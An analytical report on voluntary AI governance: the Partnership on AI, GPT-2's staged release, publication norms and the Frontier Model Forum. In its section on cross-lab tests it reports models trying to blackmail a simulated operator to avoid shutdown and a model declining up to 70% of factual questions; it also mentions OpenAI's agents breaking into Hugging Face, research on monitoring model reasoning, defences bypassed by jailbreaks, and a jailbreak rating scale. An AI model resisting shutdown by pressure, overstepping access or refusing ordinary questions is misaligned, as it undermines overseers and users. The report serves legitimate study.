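Its main recommendation is disclosure, which can be direct or indirect. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is a signal in the file that software can read, such as an invisible watermark or a signed record of where the file came from. C2PA, an open technical standard, is one way to make such a record.

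| Role | What the framework recommends | What one supporter reported |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, who make the tools | Use "best efforts" to add indirect disclosure; publish rules on acceptable use | OpenAI described building disclosure into images from its DALL·E generator |
| Creators, who make the media | Be open about how they obtained consent; disclose synthetic elements | The BBC swapped the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous and told viewers through the narration and captions |
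| Distributors, who publish or host it | Disclose synthetic content they detect with confidence; act promptly on harmful content | TikTok introduced new labelling policies and a switch that creators can use to declare AI content |

Supporters promised to join a group that would discuss the framework, attend one or two meetings in 2023 and contribute a case study every year. They did not promise to follow every recommendation. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), two members of the Partnership's staff, explained in *From Principles to Practices*, their review of the first 11 cases, that the Partnership could not force anyone to follow its guidelines but could insist on a public account of how supporters were approaching them.

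### What the case studies reported

Ten supporters submitted cases in March 2024, and the Partnership added one of its own on elections. Five more followed in November 2024. The Partnership's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* describes the final round of three cases, from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa.

Some of the cases describe real decisions. CBC News considered using AI to hide a source's identity and decided against it, partly because the software's provider took too little responsibility for misuse and partly because audiences were not yet used to the technology. The BBC had a similar problem with its documentary and used AI. Both decisions are compatible with the framework, which lists things to consider and lets each organisation decide.

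D-ID made videos in which victims of domestic violence appeared to speak after their deaths. It asked the victims' families for consent and let them help write the scripts. WITNESS wanted the framework to say more about consent when a project uses a real person's likeness, but did not think consent should always be compulsory. Leibowicz and Cardona listed clearer advice on dead or missing people among the details that would inform later versions of the framework.

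Google tested how people understand labels. It had to consider that if some content has an AI label, people may assume everything without one is real. Once people know fakes are common, someone caught on video can also claim that genuine footage is fake. Google used the research to design disclosures for YouTube, its search engine and its advertising business, and concluded that a label showing only whether AI was involved would give people too little information.

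Other cases showed the limits of disclosure. Weeks before South Africa's election in May 2024, a political party distributed an unlabeled AI-generated video of the national flag burning. Voters were outraged and the president called it treasonous. Code for Africa recommended full disclosure and better training for journalists. The Partnership accepted that these measures could not have stopped the party from making or spreading the video, but thought a label might have reduced the anger. Researchers at Stanford found that labels had limited effect on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whether or not the viewer knows it is synthetic.

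It is difficult to tell how much difference the framework itself made. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), the Partnership on AI credited the work with helping a dating app verify profiles and prepare for fake ones, and with helping a newsroom fit the risks of AI into its existing standards, but it gave no before-and-after figures. Supporters wrote their own case studies from an open-ended template, and could describe a narrow decision or their policies more broadly. Some would probably have done the same things without the framework. OpenAI and Adobe, for instance, both used the C2PA standard, which has its own backers and does not depend on the Partnership.

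The cases are still more useful than a list of signatures. Leibowicz and Cardona praised OpenAI for explaining how it had changed course on tools for detecting AI-written text, and a competitor or campaigner can learn from such an account. Bumble and TikTok both said that their work would be easier if the companies that build the tools added better signals, so the builders in the same group could see what was missing.

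### What happens if a supporter does nothing

Suppose a company that supports the framework releases a video generator with no watermark, label or other signal in its output.

1. The company might not have broken any promise, because the framework asks only for best efforts. It could say that a durable watermark was not ready, and the framework itself describes this as an unsolved technical problem.

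2. The Partnership would not inspect the product. It says it will not audit or certify organisations, and compares the framework to a constitution, "not a set of laws".

3. The company would owe a case study, but could write about another product. Staff could press for more detail, as they did with the first group.

4. Campaigners could criticise the company publicly. The framework would help them by providing a standard that the company had endorsed.

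The published terms mention no fine, expulsion or other penalty for ignoring the recommendations. Judged by the five questions, the framework does fairly well on openness but provides almost no way to respond to a breach.

Even the reporting requirement was weaker than it first appeared. All 18 supporters delivered a case study, a good result for a voluntary scheme. But the original commitment was to one every year, and the Partnership's public list has only one from each supporter, although the ten launch supporters had been in the scheme for more than two years by the time of the 2025 recommendations. The first cases took "enormous effort and time" from staff and supporters, according to Leibowicz and Cardona, who wanted a less demanding method. The Partnership then announced it was ending the collection in its existing form.

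In its 2025 recommendations, the Partnership went much further, asking organisations to publish regular reports on whether they were complying with their AI policies, set up internal audits and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. If it had made these steps a condition of supporting the framework, outsiders would have had much better evidence, though some of the 18 might have declined to join.

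Partnership on AI (2024) describes the framework as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it, which is the strongest defence of such a scheme. Governments were only starting to write rules for synthetic media in 2023, and the cases gave them examples of what companies could already do. The weakness matters more where governments do not go on to write their own rules.

### Models, documentation, incidents and jobs

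The Partnership has published guidance on several other subjects, including how researchers should decide whether to publish risky work. There is generally less evidence that anyone uses this guidance than there is for its guidance on synthetic media.

In 2023, the year leading labs set up the company-only Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership presented its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* at a meeting in London and asked for public comments. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The guidance offers developers flexible principles for managing risk as models become more capable and people find new uses for them. It covers many of the same decisions as the labs' own safety frameworks, and people from outside the companies helped draft it. But it has no public collection of case studies like the one on synthetic media, and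 no lab is publicly known to have delayed a model because of it.

The ABOUT ML project encourages developers to document each stage of building a machine learning system, from the data onwards, so that other people can understand and check it. The Partnership described it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2021 as an example for the institute's guidance on AI risk. Such a submission can influence a government standard, but it does not show that companies adopted what the Partnership recommended. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2020 that work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced companies internally, but she declined to name the companies or organisations that had taken part, so nobody outside could check.

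The AI Incident Database has been a clearer success. The Partnership announced it in November 2020 as a collection of cases in which AI systems had caused safety, fairness or other problems in the real world. It was meant to help developers learn about past failures so they could avoid repeating them. In 2022 the database moved to an independent nonprofit, and it is still running. It can use public reports, so it does not need a company's permission to record a failure of the company's product, but it can miss failures that never become public.

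The *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, published in June 2023, grew out of the project on sharing economic gains. They advise employers, developers, governments and labour organisations on how to introduce AI in ways that benefit workers. Trade unions and employers could use them in negotiations, but it is not publicly known how often they have. Companies probably have less incentive to follow these guidelines than those on synthetic media, because an employer may save money by replacing staff with AI, while a platform full of fakes loses users' trust.

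### Access Now's resignation and other criticism

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create ways of holding people accountable for harm to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year, and gave three main reasons in its letter. It had found that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role". It had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions.

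The clearest disagreement was over facial recognition. Access Now wanted a complete ban on biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Its partners included the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had campaigned for bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology. VentureBeat reported that both companies announced temporary halts to police sales in June 2020, during large protests over racial justice. The Partnership had made no recommendation that they do so.

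Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition to detect deepfakes. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and would not always be the best organisation to take a stand.

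Her first point was reasonable in 2020, and the synthetic media framework later gave it some support. The same two companies, Meta and Microsoft, eventually published accounts of their labelling decisions under their own names. This also improved on the Partnership's earlier practice, criticised by VentureBeat, of rarely naming the members who had contributed to its policy papers.

Her answer on facial recognition is less convincing. The Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to assess people awaiting trial, so it could take a firm position on a divisive technology. Courts and prisons use those algorithms, and opposing them probably did little harm to the largest members. Opposing facial recognition would have affected products that Amazon and Microsoft sold. This does not prove that the companies prevented such a position, because nonprofit members may have disagreed too. But a body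 that needs broad agreement among its members will find it hardest to act when doing so would seriously harm a member's interests.

The Partnership has also struggled to include Chinese companies. In October 2018, Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, became the first to join, but it left in 2020 as relations between the United States and China worsened. Relying on one company's membership was a fragile way to include Chinese developers. Any shared safety standard will be weaker without them, because China is one of the two countries that lead the field.

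Academic critics argue more broadly that companies use voluntary schemes to look responsible and put off regulation. Leibowicz and Cardona cite Alyssa Wong's work on self-regulation, published by a University of Toronto research institute, and concede that the charge "is often true" and that it is understandable that critics see such frameworks as a facade. They reply that there were no specific laws on synthetic media that could keep up with the technology, that organisations wanted guidance, and that required case studies gave the public some means of holding supporters to account. They hoped civil society groups would in future be able to question the companies' accounts and demand more detail.

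That reply is fair but incomplete. The framework did not prevent any government from passing a law, and governments can learn from the cases. But the case studies were not designed to establish whether companies used their support for the framework to argue against regulation.

### Measuring progress from 2026

On 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance, the Partnership on AI announced two projects meant to find out whether promises about AI lead to results. Rebecca Finlay, who had succeeded Lyons, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof, which she described as "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice.

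The first project, the Global AI Progress Hub, is an online record of what organisations are doing to make AI trustworthy. The Partnership has invited organisations from several sectors to document their actions, progress and the effects. The Hub will use a common framework to measure progress, and will cover AI's effects on human connection, well-being, jobs and the economy. It will also begin to track the results of commitments made at international summits. The public will get access in spring 2027.

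The second project is an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, which will assess the data in the Hub. The Partnership calls the assessment independent and says people from many kinds of organisation will guide its methods.

The organisations supply the data about themselves, as they did for the synthetic media cases. Early contributors include BBC StoryWorks, the BBC's commercial content studio, and New America, a think tank, through its series on AI for middle powers. Neither trains frontier models. Partners are also helping to pay for the work, so some of the organisations in the record may be funding the people who assess it. A BBC employee was vice-chair of the Partnership's board in December 2025.

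Finlay's word "verified" is the most important part of the plan and the least developed. In its announcement, the Partnership did not say how it would check a submission, what evidence it would ask for or what it would do about a false one. To verify a lab's report that outside experts test its models before release, for example, someone would need to know which version the experts received, how long they had, whether they could publish their findings and whether the lab changed anything as a result. A common form with those questions would be a considerable improvement on the present mixture of blog posts and system cards, even if the lab filled it in alone, and it would be better still if an assessor could also speak to the testers.

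The Hub may suffer from selective reporting too. Organisations with good records have the most reason to take part, and those that do can choose which actions to submit. The average of the entries could then improve from year to year while practice across the industry stayed the same or got worse. The annual report could reduce this problem by listing the organisations that declined to contribute and the questions contributors left blank. The Partnership has not said whether it will do so.

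## What labs publish and share, from GPT-2 to joint safety tests

In 2019, the Partnership on AI began working on how to publish risky research after OpenAI, one of its partners, announced a model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. AI researchers usually put their code and trained models online with their papers so that others can check the results and build on them. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) describes OpenAI's decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

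### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages, and could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured by their number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. The larger versions wrote more coherently. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and fake posts. It released only the smallest version and withheld the training code and data.

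At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted a fuller plan, called staged release, to publish the models from weakest to strongest and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or believed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Other researchers could probably reproduce the full model, but a delay would allow time for debate |
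| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, though none had published the largest size |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research groups worked with OpenAI on the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text they generated, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

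*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the experiment, summarises the contract it offered partners. A partner had to report on its work every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety concern. A partner who published something embarrassing might also worry about losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, which would reduce that worry.

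### What OpenAI and its partners found

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. When OpenAI released the largest model, it cited the small increase over the 774-million model as one reason. That reasoning is sensible for a single release, but a lab that compares each model only with the previous one could, after many small increases, release a model it would never have released in one step. The researchers also found that readers who noticed mistakes in a story often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

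The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI still released the model, reasoning that motivated people could build their own version anyway.

OpenAI also developed a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but judged this too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a website has a million posts, 1% of them by GPT-2, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both GPT-2 and human posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI thought was probably the minimum for a working system, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

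OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse. It found some discussion but no sign that anyone had written code for an attack. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had attracted them. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.

This result doesn't show that the delay worked. Staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been useful enough for spammers to bother with. A little evidence supports the second explanation. Between OpenAI's August and November releases, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they said they had built it so that others could use and improve it. OpenAI still saw no misuse by November, although a few months is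 a short test.

### The objections

Some researchers thought the caution was needless. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) argued that public awareness doesn't protect people from destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but does make them much harder to fool with deceptive ones such as Photoshop. He therefore wanted the public to learn about text generators as quickly as possible. He also thought OpenAI's samples were too incoherent to be dangerous, but added a correction because he had linked to the wrong set and the right ones were better.

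The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also applies better to propaganda than to spam, which causes trouble through its volume even if hardly anyone believes it. The Cornell readers' willingness to excuse mistakes suggests public scepticism may develop slowly.

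Others worried that withholding the model would harm science. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, argued in a live discussion with OpenAI researchers that it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious users. A Lawfare article also argued that closed publication favours large institutions, but said OpenAI had reduced the problem by sharing with trusted partners. Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without a lasting gain in safety.

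The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected mainly to OpenAI's methods. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before academics could, and had listed general risks without assessing them in detail. It had also called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the company responsible, waits for a fix and then publishes. No company could fix the public's exposure to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The later stages of the release addressed part of this criticism, since OpenAI gave academics access and released the full model after nine months.

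Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, set out the case for releasing GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. A few days later, he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly.

Bowman's point about lasting safety was the hardest to answer, because one lab's delay lasts only until another publishes something similar. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to release his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown team released its copy, partly to show how feasible replication was. OpenAI had trouble finding out how far other groups had got, because few people wanted to discuss unpublished work and it was often unclear whom to ask. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication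 between labs.

### The Partnership's six recommendations

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a discussion on publication in March 2019 and began a joint project that June. The Partnership also studied how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous findings. It published the result, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, in May 2021.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose more in papers; make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
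| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; commend people who identify harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Consider in peer review whether authors have thought about consequences; set up a separate review of papers for risk |

The Partnership wanted researchers to add three things to their papers: what the work contributed and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used. Researchers who developed a new way to alter video, for example, could explain that film-makers might use it for special effects, acknowledge that others might use it to make sexual fakes of real people, and point readers to methods for detecting altered images. Reviewers could then consider both the benefits and the risks.

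Early review is probably the most useful of the six. Researchers can still choose a safer design at the start of a project, but by the time the paper is finished they have spent months on it and want the credit. Conferences have more power than the Partnership because they can reject a paper, but a lab can avoid them by publishing on its own website. The Partnership also put off agreeing on a way to rank research by risk. Until there is one, two careful labs could reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

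It warned that its own proposals could give people a false sense of security, discourage legitimate research or cause resentment if conferences introduced them badly. One of the largest AI conferences had already tried some of these ideas.

### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, which did not count towards the page limit. The organisers gave limited guidance, but said what researchers doing theoretical work could write if they foresaw no effect on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021) reports earlier research which found that authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples.

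Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300 statements. The statements covered privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and varied in how specific and certain they were. Some recommended ways to reduce harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examined all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. It concluded that conferences need to give authors better incentives and clearer expectations.

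Both studies examined what authors wrote, which is much easier to measure than whether writing it led anyone to change an experiment or withhold a result. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, discusses why authors might avoid controversial subjects in these statements. Describing a serious danger gives reviewers a reason to hesitate, so a bland paragraph is safer. Research can also be far removed from its uses, and someone who improves a general training method may have no idea who will apply it.

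In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its required broader impact statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. Set questions are clearer and make answers easier to compare, but authors can answer them with less thought than a written statement takes.

### From staged release to secrecy

In 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, offering it through an API and keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own computers. OpenAI said this would help pay for its research and let it cut off anyone who misused the model. The second advantage is real, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

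In March 2023, OpenAI broke with its earlier practice and published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's risks, including harmful answers that an early version had given to testers. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was then a more important reason for the omissions than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

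Google DeepMind, which had a stronger tradition of publishing, changed its rules later. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists said the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the lab had held back research showing that Google's models were weaker than others, and research on flaws in OpenAI's models.

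Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws before publication. This practice would justify delaying a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT, but it would not explain suppressing a finding that Google's own model performed poorly.

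Secrecy may have made it harder for Google DeepMind to keep its staff. Citing Zeki, which tracks where researchers work, Fortune (2026) reported that the lab's losses to rivals had worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These destinations suggest that the rules were only part of the reason, since Anthropic and OpenAI also keep most of their training methods secret.

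The wider trend is towards less disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, computing, models and effects on users. In December 2025 the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies. Companies revealed least about training data, computing and how people use their products, all of which outsiders need to know about to check a safety claim.

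In August 2025 OpenAI made a notable exception to its secrecy and released the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to make the larger model dangerous by giving it extra training in biology and cyber attacks, and found that it stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This was a more demanding version of what the Middlebury team had done in 2019.

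### Rivals testing each other's models

Labs still share some safety work with competitors, including confidential information about threats exchanged through the Frontier Model Forum. In the most direct public example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their findings on 27 August.

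| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Better results | o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall | Claude was good at obeying a developer's rules when a user tried to override them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks | Claude was generally easier than o3 to trick into breaking safety rules |
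| A trade-off or shared problem | Models from both labs sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual tests, so it made fewer false claims but was less useful |

Each lab in the exchange chose its own tests and knew its own models better, so the results do not rank the models fairly. All the models had already been released, so a bad result could not delay a release. Still, each lab learned something its own staff might have missed, and each published findings in which a competitor did better. These findings are more informative than a lab's account of its own model, because a rival has no reason to hide the model's flaws.

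Competition still limited access between the two companies. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude and accused OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, according to Wired. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons between models. The companies were able to separate these uses from others, but Anthropic decided which ones to allow.

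Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. In July 2025, about 40 people, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. They argued that this monitoring gives developers a valuable way to spot bad intentions, but that new training methods could easily destroy it. They urged labs to measure how well it works and publish the results, which OpenAI later did for GPT-6 Astra.

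In October 2025, researchers from the same three labs and several universities tested 12 published defences against attacks that trick models into misbehaving. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had stopped nearly all attacks in their original published tests. Work like this does a lab little commercial harm, because competitors learn which defences are weak but not how to build a better model.

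### Safety or advantage?

Withholding technical details can serve both safety and commercial interests. A detailed description of GPT-4's training might have helped a careless developer build something dangerous, and would certainly have helped OpenAI's competitors. The danger can be real even when a lab has a commercial motive, so it is more useful to ask what the lab would do differently if safety were its only reason for withholding details.

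A lab that withholds material only because it fears misuse would be willing to show it to people who could not exploit it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 by giving academics access under contract. Such a lab can also let an outside tester or a regulator read its training methods in confidence, and a refusal would suggest that it has another reason for withholding them.

The kind of material a lab withholds is also evidence of its motive. Instructions for getting round a safeguard can help an attacker until someone repairs the flaw. A low score on an ordinary test helps attackers very little but can lose the company customers, so suppressing one is strong evidence of a commercial motive. If the claims that Google DeepMind held back unflattering results are accurate, safety is a poor explanation for its decision.

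A delay for safety should also end once the danger has passed. Security researchers wait until a flaw is fixed, and OpenAI tied the stages of GPT-2's release, at least loosely, to evidence about misuse. Google DeepMind's fixed six-month wait is a long time in a race between AI companies, but it has no obvious connection to whether anyone has dealt with a risk. The company might have had such a connection in mind, and could show it by giving the reason for each delay.

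What a company gives up by withholding something is also useful evidence. It loses almost nothing by leaving a training method out of a paper, and may benefit commercially, but it loses sales when it holds back a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-2 is harder to judge this way. OpenAI was not selling the model and lost some goodwill among researchers, but it also gained a great deal of publicity a month before it set up a company to attract investors. François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building AI models, called the episode a publicity stunt.

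Internal records would settle many of these cases. When a lab's reviewers delay a paper, they could record whether the reason is misuse, a security flaw, a patent or a competitor, and what would have to change before they release it. An outside auditor could check a sample of those entries against the papers, and the lab could publish the totals without revealing the research.

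## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

Labs use the Frontier Model Forum to exchange some of the safety information they will not publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and three of them are now working on a second organisation that would set safety standards for the most capable models. The Forum can advise its members and pass on their warnings, but it has no known power to punish them, and the new body might not have one either.

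### Who can join, and who decides

Only companies can join the Frontier Model Forum. *Membership*, a 2024 version of its entry rules, requires an applicant to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish its guidelines for testing them, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and third-party evaluation, and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

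The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A company whose best model is almost a year behind the leader's can therefore still qualify.

To meet these conditions, an applicant must have a process that can stop a release, not just sign a pledge. But the conditions are for joining, and the published rules do not specify who checks that a member still meets them or whether the Forum can expel one that doesn't.

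Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members, all American. In August 2026 its home page listed only the four founders, but the Forum had not announced any departures.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board seat for each of the six. The directors included Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. None was a chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally has the final say on releases, so a director who agrees to a new practice still has to persuade a more senior colleague to adopt it.

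Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while the Partnership on AI took in $9 million in 2024. If all six companies paid the same, each gave about $500,000 in 2025, and losing one would cut the Forum's income by a sixth. The Forum says it does not lobby, although it comments on draft government guidance and testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June 2026.

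### Reports and a scale for jailbreaks

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports published by September 2026. The reports cover testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors and managing cyber risks. The Forum described its report on capability tests as a snapshot of current practice, so a lab that already does what its competitors do may not have to change much to follow it.

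Some of the briefs deal with problems that one lab would struggle to solve alone. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests. Companies would publish some results, show others only to trusted experts and keep the rest private. Limiting publication is sensible because a detailed result could help an attacker choose a model. Outsiders would still need a way to check that a company had not put an embarrassing result in the private tier.

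In June 2026 the Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents, and the next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The advice may have been good, but it was not binding on members.

The Forum's most practical recent work is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Companies already have their own scales, so one lab's "serious" may be another's "moderate". The draft gives a jailbreak from zero to three points on each of four measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*:

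- Capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. A three means that the model becomes about as useful for cyber attacks as it would be with no safeguards.
- Capability scope: how many kinds of attack it works for. A zero means one specific action or target, and a three means at least two unrelated categories.
- Ease of deployment: how easily someone can use it.
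- Ease of discovery: how easily someone can find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change it. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already hire services that do this, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better, even if the jailbreak is easy to use.

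Measuring gain against existing tools helps security staff decide what to fix first, but the baseline changes as those tools improve. If unprotected models become much better at hacking by 2028, a jailbreak that would score three today could score zero, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it. A low score would then mean only that the jailbreak adds little to the existing danger. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

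### Sharing threats between competitors

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement that lets them share information about vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data; threats, such as evidence that someone is trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, for instance in weapons design or hacking.

A lab that discovers a jailbreak can send it to its competitors, who can test and repair their own models before criminals find the same flaw. Sharing jailbreaks, like joint research on attacks, does the lab little commercial harm, so the temptation to cheat, which makes other safety agreements fragile, is fairly weak here.

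The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cyber security requests that could have either legitimate or dangerous purposes. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier labs.

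The Forum gave no numbers, so readers can't tell how many warnings members shared, how quickly they acted, or whether some mostly received information and rarely sent any. It could publish totals for each category without revealing any flaws. The agreement is also voluntary, and the public description mentions no duty to report an incident. The Forum's original mandate on sharing included government and civil society, but it was still aiming to build channels to governments "as needed".

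### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for research by people outside the labs. The donors were the Estonian technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum describes the fund as a $12 million initiative.

| Round | Recipients | Amount | Average grant |
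|---|---|---|---|
| First, begun in 2024 | 12 | $4 million | About $333,000 |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | About $473,000 |

One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images that measures whether a model can help someone troubleshoot practical work with viruses. This is closer to the real danger than an ordinary biology exam, because a model that has memorised a textbook may still be no use to a person whose experiment has failed. Labs, regulators and academics can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but, as of the annual report, was withholding them while it reviewed whether publication would be dangerous.

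The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran the fund. The Forum took over because Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The change removed some of the distance between the companies and the researchers who test their models. An organisation with only company employees on its board now manages grants for work that might embarrass those companies, though there is no evidence that it has refused a project for that reason. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, so its choice of subjects matters more.

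### A board without outsiders

In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. In September 2024, a Forum page still included the plan, with members to come from universities and civil society. By September 2026, the same page no longer mentioned the board.

A company-only board lets members discuss an unrepaired flaw with less fear that it will leak, and agree on technical details without first settling whether anyone should build such systems at all. The Partnership on AI, whose mixed board gives nonprofits half the seats, has struggled to take positions that divide its members. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum has set up a working channel for rival companies to share confidential information.

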